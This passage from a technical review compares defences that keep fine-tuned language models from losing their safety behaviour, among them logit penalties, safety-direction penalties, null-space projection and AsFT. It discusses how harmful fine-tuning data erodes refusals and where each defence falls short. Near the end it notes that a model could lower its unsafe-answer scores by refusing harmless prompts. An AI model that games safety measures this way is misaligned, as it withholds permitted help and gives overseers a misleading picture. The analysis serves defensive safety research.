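The researchers also tested LDIFS, which penalises the squared distance between the two models' hidden states at every fifth layer, but left it out of their summary comparison. The best method overall mixed in extra examples whose answers were much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned one. Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, which made answers to general questions less coherent, so they filtered these out. Protection against emergent misalignment therefore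 doesn't have to come from refusals, and a Fisher matrix measured only on refusals may miss the weights that matter for this protection.

### Holding a few words still

Safety token regularization needs no safety prompts during training. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, chose words that are common in refusals, such as "I" and "cannot", and penalised changes to their raw scores at every position in the fine-tuning data:

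$$\frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_k\big(z^{\text{ref}}_{t,k}-z_{t,k}\big)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of positions, $z_{t,k}$ is the model's score for word $k$ at position $t$, and $z^{\text{ref}}_{t,k}$ is the reference model's score.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Before | LoRA | LoRA with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Alpaca | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
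| 100 harmful examples | Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 62.3% | 0.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | Llama-3-8B | 12.7% | 47.3% | 13.5% |

*Share of harmful answers in Bach and Tran's experiments, with a penalty on the word "I". The Alpaca runs used LoRA at rank 32.*

In a separate Alpaca comparison, the ASR fell from 16.7% to 2.9%, while the loss on held-out examples rose only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.80. Each training step took about a third longer.

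The formula does not guarantee this protection. Suppose the scores for "I" and "Sure" at the start of an answer are 10 and 5, so the model almost always chooses "I" over "Sure". If fine-tuning raises the score of "Sure" to 15, the model almost always chooses "Sure", but the penalty is still zero because the score for "I" hasn't changed.

The method may work mainly by limiting how far the last hidden state can move, rather than by targeting refusal words. If the output matrix is frozen, each word's score is a fixed weighted sum of the last hidden state, so keeping the score constant also stops that state from moving along one direction. Bach and Tran found that penalising randomly chosen words also made the model safer. Learning without Forgetting, which holds the whole state still, also did well at preserving refusals after maths training.

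The results on harmful data may be harder to reproduce in a fine-tuning service. Bach and Tran generally used a larger $\lambda$ for high-risk datasets than for harmless ones, but a provider may not know which kind a customer has uploaded.

### Holding a safety direction still

The Safety-Direction Penalty acts on hidden states in the middle and later layers. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, paired each of 520 harmful requests with a refusal and with a compliant answer. In each layer $\ell$, the average difference between the resulting hidden states gives a safety direction $\hat S_\ell$. The penalty is the squared movement along that direction, averaged over a chosen set of layers $M$:

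$$\frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\Big[\hat S_\ell^\top\big(h_{\theta,\ell}-h_{\theta_0,\ell}\big)\Big]^2$$

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless examples of long step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Measure | Before | Ordinary | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Harmful requests fulfilled | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| 3B | Science questions correct | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| 7B | Harmful requests fulfilled | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
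| 7B | Science questions correct | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |

*Results from Zhu and colleagues.*

The penalty prevented the loss of safety, but both models answered fewer science questions correctly than after ordinary fine-tuning. With 448 questions and one run each, those drops could be due to chance. Some competition maths scores rose and others fell, but these are noisy too, with only 30 problems per test. The penalty also made the 7B model less likely to use the extended thinking shown in the training examples, which is a more serious concern. After ordinary fine-tuning, the harmful answers were concentrated in those long responses, so some of the safety gain may come from the model not learning to write long responses.

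Zhu and colleagues needed two attempts to get the 3B result. They first penalised layers 20 to 26. Movement along the safety direction in those layers fell almost to zero, but the model was still unsafe because the movement continued in later layers. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 solved this. They chose the layers using the same harmful prompts that they later used to report safety, so the method may do less well on new prompts.

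Ordinary fine-tuning made the model less safe in only two of the seven settings tested. It did not do so in either of two runs on the 14B model, and Gemma 3 4B fulfilled fewer harmful requests afterwards. The evidence that the penalty works therefore comes from two sizes of one model family, and the main experiments don't compare the penalty with any other defence.

### Is constraining the weights enough?

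Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that no constraint on weights alone can preserve safety. If a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, small changes alter the result by about

$$W_0\,\Delta h+\Delta W\,h_0$$

where $W_0$ and $h_0$ are the original weights and input. Even when $\Delta W$ is zero, they argue, a change in the input still reaches the output.

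If every weight in the model is held fixed, a given prompt always produces the same hidden states. But a layer's hidden states can change even when its own weights are fixed, because changes to earlier weights can alter its input. Peng and colleagues' weight constraint allows this, since it covers only one matrix in each of the middle layers. A Fisher penalty on all the weights avoids this problem in principle, because the gradient for each weight includes its effect on everything that follows.

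They also argue that constraining hidden states on a sample of prompts leaves the model free to change on others. This is correct, but the same is true of a weight constraint or a Fisher matrix measured on a sample.

Their weight constraint is a null-space projection. They run the reference model on harmful prompts, collect a layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$, and allow only weight changes that satisfy

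$$\Delta W\,X\approx0$$

so the layer's output on those inputs hardly changes. To do this, they find the eigenvectors of $XX^\top$ with very small eigenvalues and project each update onto them.

$XX^\top$ is the input factor $A$ in K-FAC, up to scale. K-FAC estimates the Fisher penalty for a change as $\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W^\top G\,\Delta W A)$, which is zero whenever $\Delta W A=0$, whatever the gradient factor $G$ is. Null-space projection therefore gives Fisher-like protection without gradients or written refusals, and it doesn't weaken when the model is confident. But it is stricter than necessary, because it blocks changes along directions that are common in harmful prompts even if those directions don't affect the answer.

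If a developer applied the projection exactly to every weight matrix, the hidden states on the sampled prompts would never change, so the measurement would stay accurate for those prompts throughout training. A Fisher matrix can't guarantee this. Peng and colleagues lose this advantage because they leave most of the matrices unconstrained.

Their full method, Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints, adds a penalty on hidden states. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. They then penalise changes in the 100 features most closely linked to refusals. The ablation shows what each part contributes:

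| Model | Ordinary | Weights only | Hidden states only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 19.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

*Share of unsafe answers, averaged over the three tasks in Peng and colleagues' ablation. The paper gives 17.8% for Llama-2 with weights only and 19.0% for Llama-3 with hidden states only, which don't match its own scores for the separate tasks.*

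The weight constraint alone achieved 82% to 95% of the full method's improvement on three models and did better than the full method on Mistral. Adding the hidden-state penalty usually helps, but the results don't support the claim that it is necessary. The penalty also takes the longest to prepare, since training its autoencoder took about 6.5 hours on one GPU, compared with 18 minutes to prepare the projection. After this preparation, the full method added less than 10% to the training time.

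The full method's average task scores roughly matched or exceeded those of ordinary fine-tuning. However, the ordinary runs processed one example at a time, and small batches weakened safety in the experiments by Kim, Kwak and colleagues. A better-tuned ordinary run would probably have given unsafe answers less often.

### Using the difference between aligned and base weights

AsFT (Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning) needs no safety examples. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's and call the difference $d$. They then penalise the part of each update that is perpendicular to it:

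$$\lambda\,\lVert(I-C)\,\Delta W\rVert^2,\qquad C=d\,(d^\top d)^{-1}d^\top$$

Taken literally, the formula gives either an ordinary penalty or none. If $d$ is one long list of weight differences, $C$ exempts only one direction out of billions, so the penalty is almost the same as one on all weight changes. If $d$ is a square matrix of full rank, $C$ is the identity matrix and the penalty is always zero. The program presumably uses an approximation between the two.

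In an ablation meant to show that the direction $d$ matters, penalising movement perpendicular to $d$ made the model safer, while penalising movement along $d$ did not. If $d$ is a single direction, a plain weight penalty would have the same effect as the perpendicular one, since both restrict nearly every possible change. The main comparisons don't include a plain penalty.

After training on a news-sorting task with a tenth of the data harmful, AsFT reportedly reduced the average share of unsafe answers on four models from 43.1% to 7.6%, while accuracy fell only from 88.3% to 87.8%. Any $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10 worked, so it needs much less careful tuning than EWC's. Safe LoRA uses the same weight difference to correct a LoRA update after training. It projects the update onto the safety subspace when the original and projected versions are too dissimilar (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned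 LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' test, Safe LoRA left 12.2% of answers unsafe, with 84.8% accuracy.

AsFT did much worse on its new task in tests by Kim, Won and colleagues. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it reduced the ASR from 20.8% to 5.3%, but also reduced maths accuracy from 41.2% to 19.7%. SafeDelta, which edits the weights after fine-tuning, gave an ASR of 5.6% and maths accuracy of 19.8%. Ponkshe and colleagues had measured maths accuracy of about 20% for Llama-2-7B before any maths training, so both methods may have prevented or removed nearly all the learning. On the 13B model, both methods scored exactly 28.43% in maths, as one would expect if they had left the model almost unchanged.

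Kim, Won and colleagues' own method, which freezes safety-critical coefficients after a change of coordinates, avoided this loss. It also worked well with methods that choose safer training data, such as SEAL. Adding it to SEAL on the 13B model reduced the ASR from 10.3% to 1.0% and raised the maths score from 45.2% to 48.7%. Ordinary maths training did little damage to the safety of newer models. The ASR afterwards was only 3.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 5.4% for Gemma-2-9B, and the method lowered each by less than one percentage point.

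### What theory says about data and weights

Chen and colleagues, who proved the bound on safety loss within a fixed distance of the reference model, also analysed training that includes a safety loss. If $\lambda$ is the weight on that loss, the gap between the model's task loss and the lowest possible task loss is at most

$$\lambda\sum_{x\in\text{both}}\hat D(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

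The sum covers only prompts that occur in both datasets. $\hat D(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ occurs in the safety data, $\hat\mu$ gives the safe answers and $\mu_f$ gives the answers in the task data. If the task data contains only maths problems and the safety data only requests for help making bombs, they share no prompts, so the bound is zero and adding safety data should do no harm. With poisoned task data, the same request can have opposite answers in the two datasets, and the bound becomes large.

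The claim that replay does not reduce performance assumes that the model can represent the ideal answers to both sets of prompts at once. Training may not find such a model, and replay did lower maths scores slightly in Alssum and colleagues' tests.

Another theorem shows that when developers no longer have the original safety data and use a substitute, the safety gap depends on how closely the substitute's prompts and answers match the originals. In the experiments, substitute answers from GPT-4 protected the original behaviour better than an older OpenAI model's answers to the same questions, because GPT-4 had also written the original answers. This favours a KL penalty over written refusals, since the penalty uses the reference model's own answers.

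For training that limits the distance from the reference model, Chen and colleagues give a bound of

$$G_f(\theta)\le G_f(\theta_0)-\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{2L'}$$

where $G_f$ is the gap in task loss, $g$ is the task gradient at the start and $L'$ limits how quickly the gradient changes. This can't be right for every distance limit $\varepsilon$, because a model that is hardly allowed to move can hardly improve. The proof requires a step of length $\lVert g\rVert/L'$. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than that, the guaranteed improvement is only $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert-\tfrac12L'\varepsilon^2$.

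In one set of experiments, limiting how far the parameters could move restricted task learning more than adding data from the original behaviour did. The limit was unweighted, and Fisher weights are supposed to reduce this restriction by letting parameters move further in harmless directions.

### One method in three papers

The three papers that test AsFT on Llama-2-7B-Chat with GSM8K maths problems show how little the published scores can be compared:

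| Tested by | Unsafe answers, ordinary | Unsafe answers, AsFT | Maths score, ordinary | Maths score, AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues | 56.0% | 14.4% | 23.8% | 26.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | 52.2% | 20.3% | 70.8% | 57.4% |
| Kim, Won and colleagues | 20.8% | 5.3% | 41.2% | 19.7% |

AsFT improved maths accuracy in its own paper but halved it in another, partly because the set-ups differed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained with LoRA on data that were one-tenth harmful, while Peng and colleagues trained all the weights on harmless data. Kim, Won and colleagues averaged results across plain harmful requests and three kinds of attack and counted refusal phrases, while the other two papers used a trained classifier. The 70.8% maths score is far above the others for the same model, and none of these differences obviously explains it.

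AsFT's ranking against other methods also varies between tests. Lisa's alternating training scored much lower than AsFT on maths in Peng and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, but higher in Kim, Won and colleagues' tests on the 13B model.

*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem across more than thirty methods, which researchers typically test on their own fine-tuned models with their own judges and baselines. Its software library runs different methods on the same models and scores them with the same tests. The library reports refusals of harmless prompts that sound alarming separately, so a model can't raise its safety score by refusing them. The main results for safety token regularization, the Safety-Direction Penalty, coupled constraints, AsFT and weight-space reparameterization don't include a measure of over-refusal, so some of their low rates of unsafe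 answers could come from models that refuse too much.
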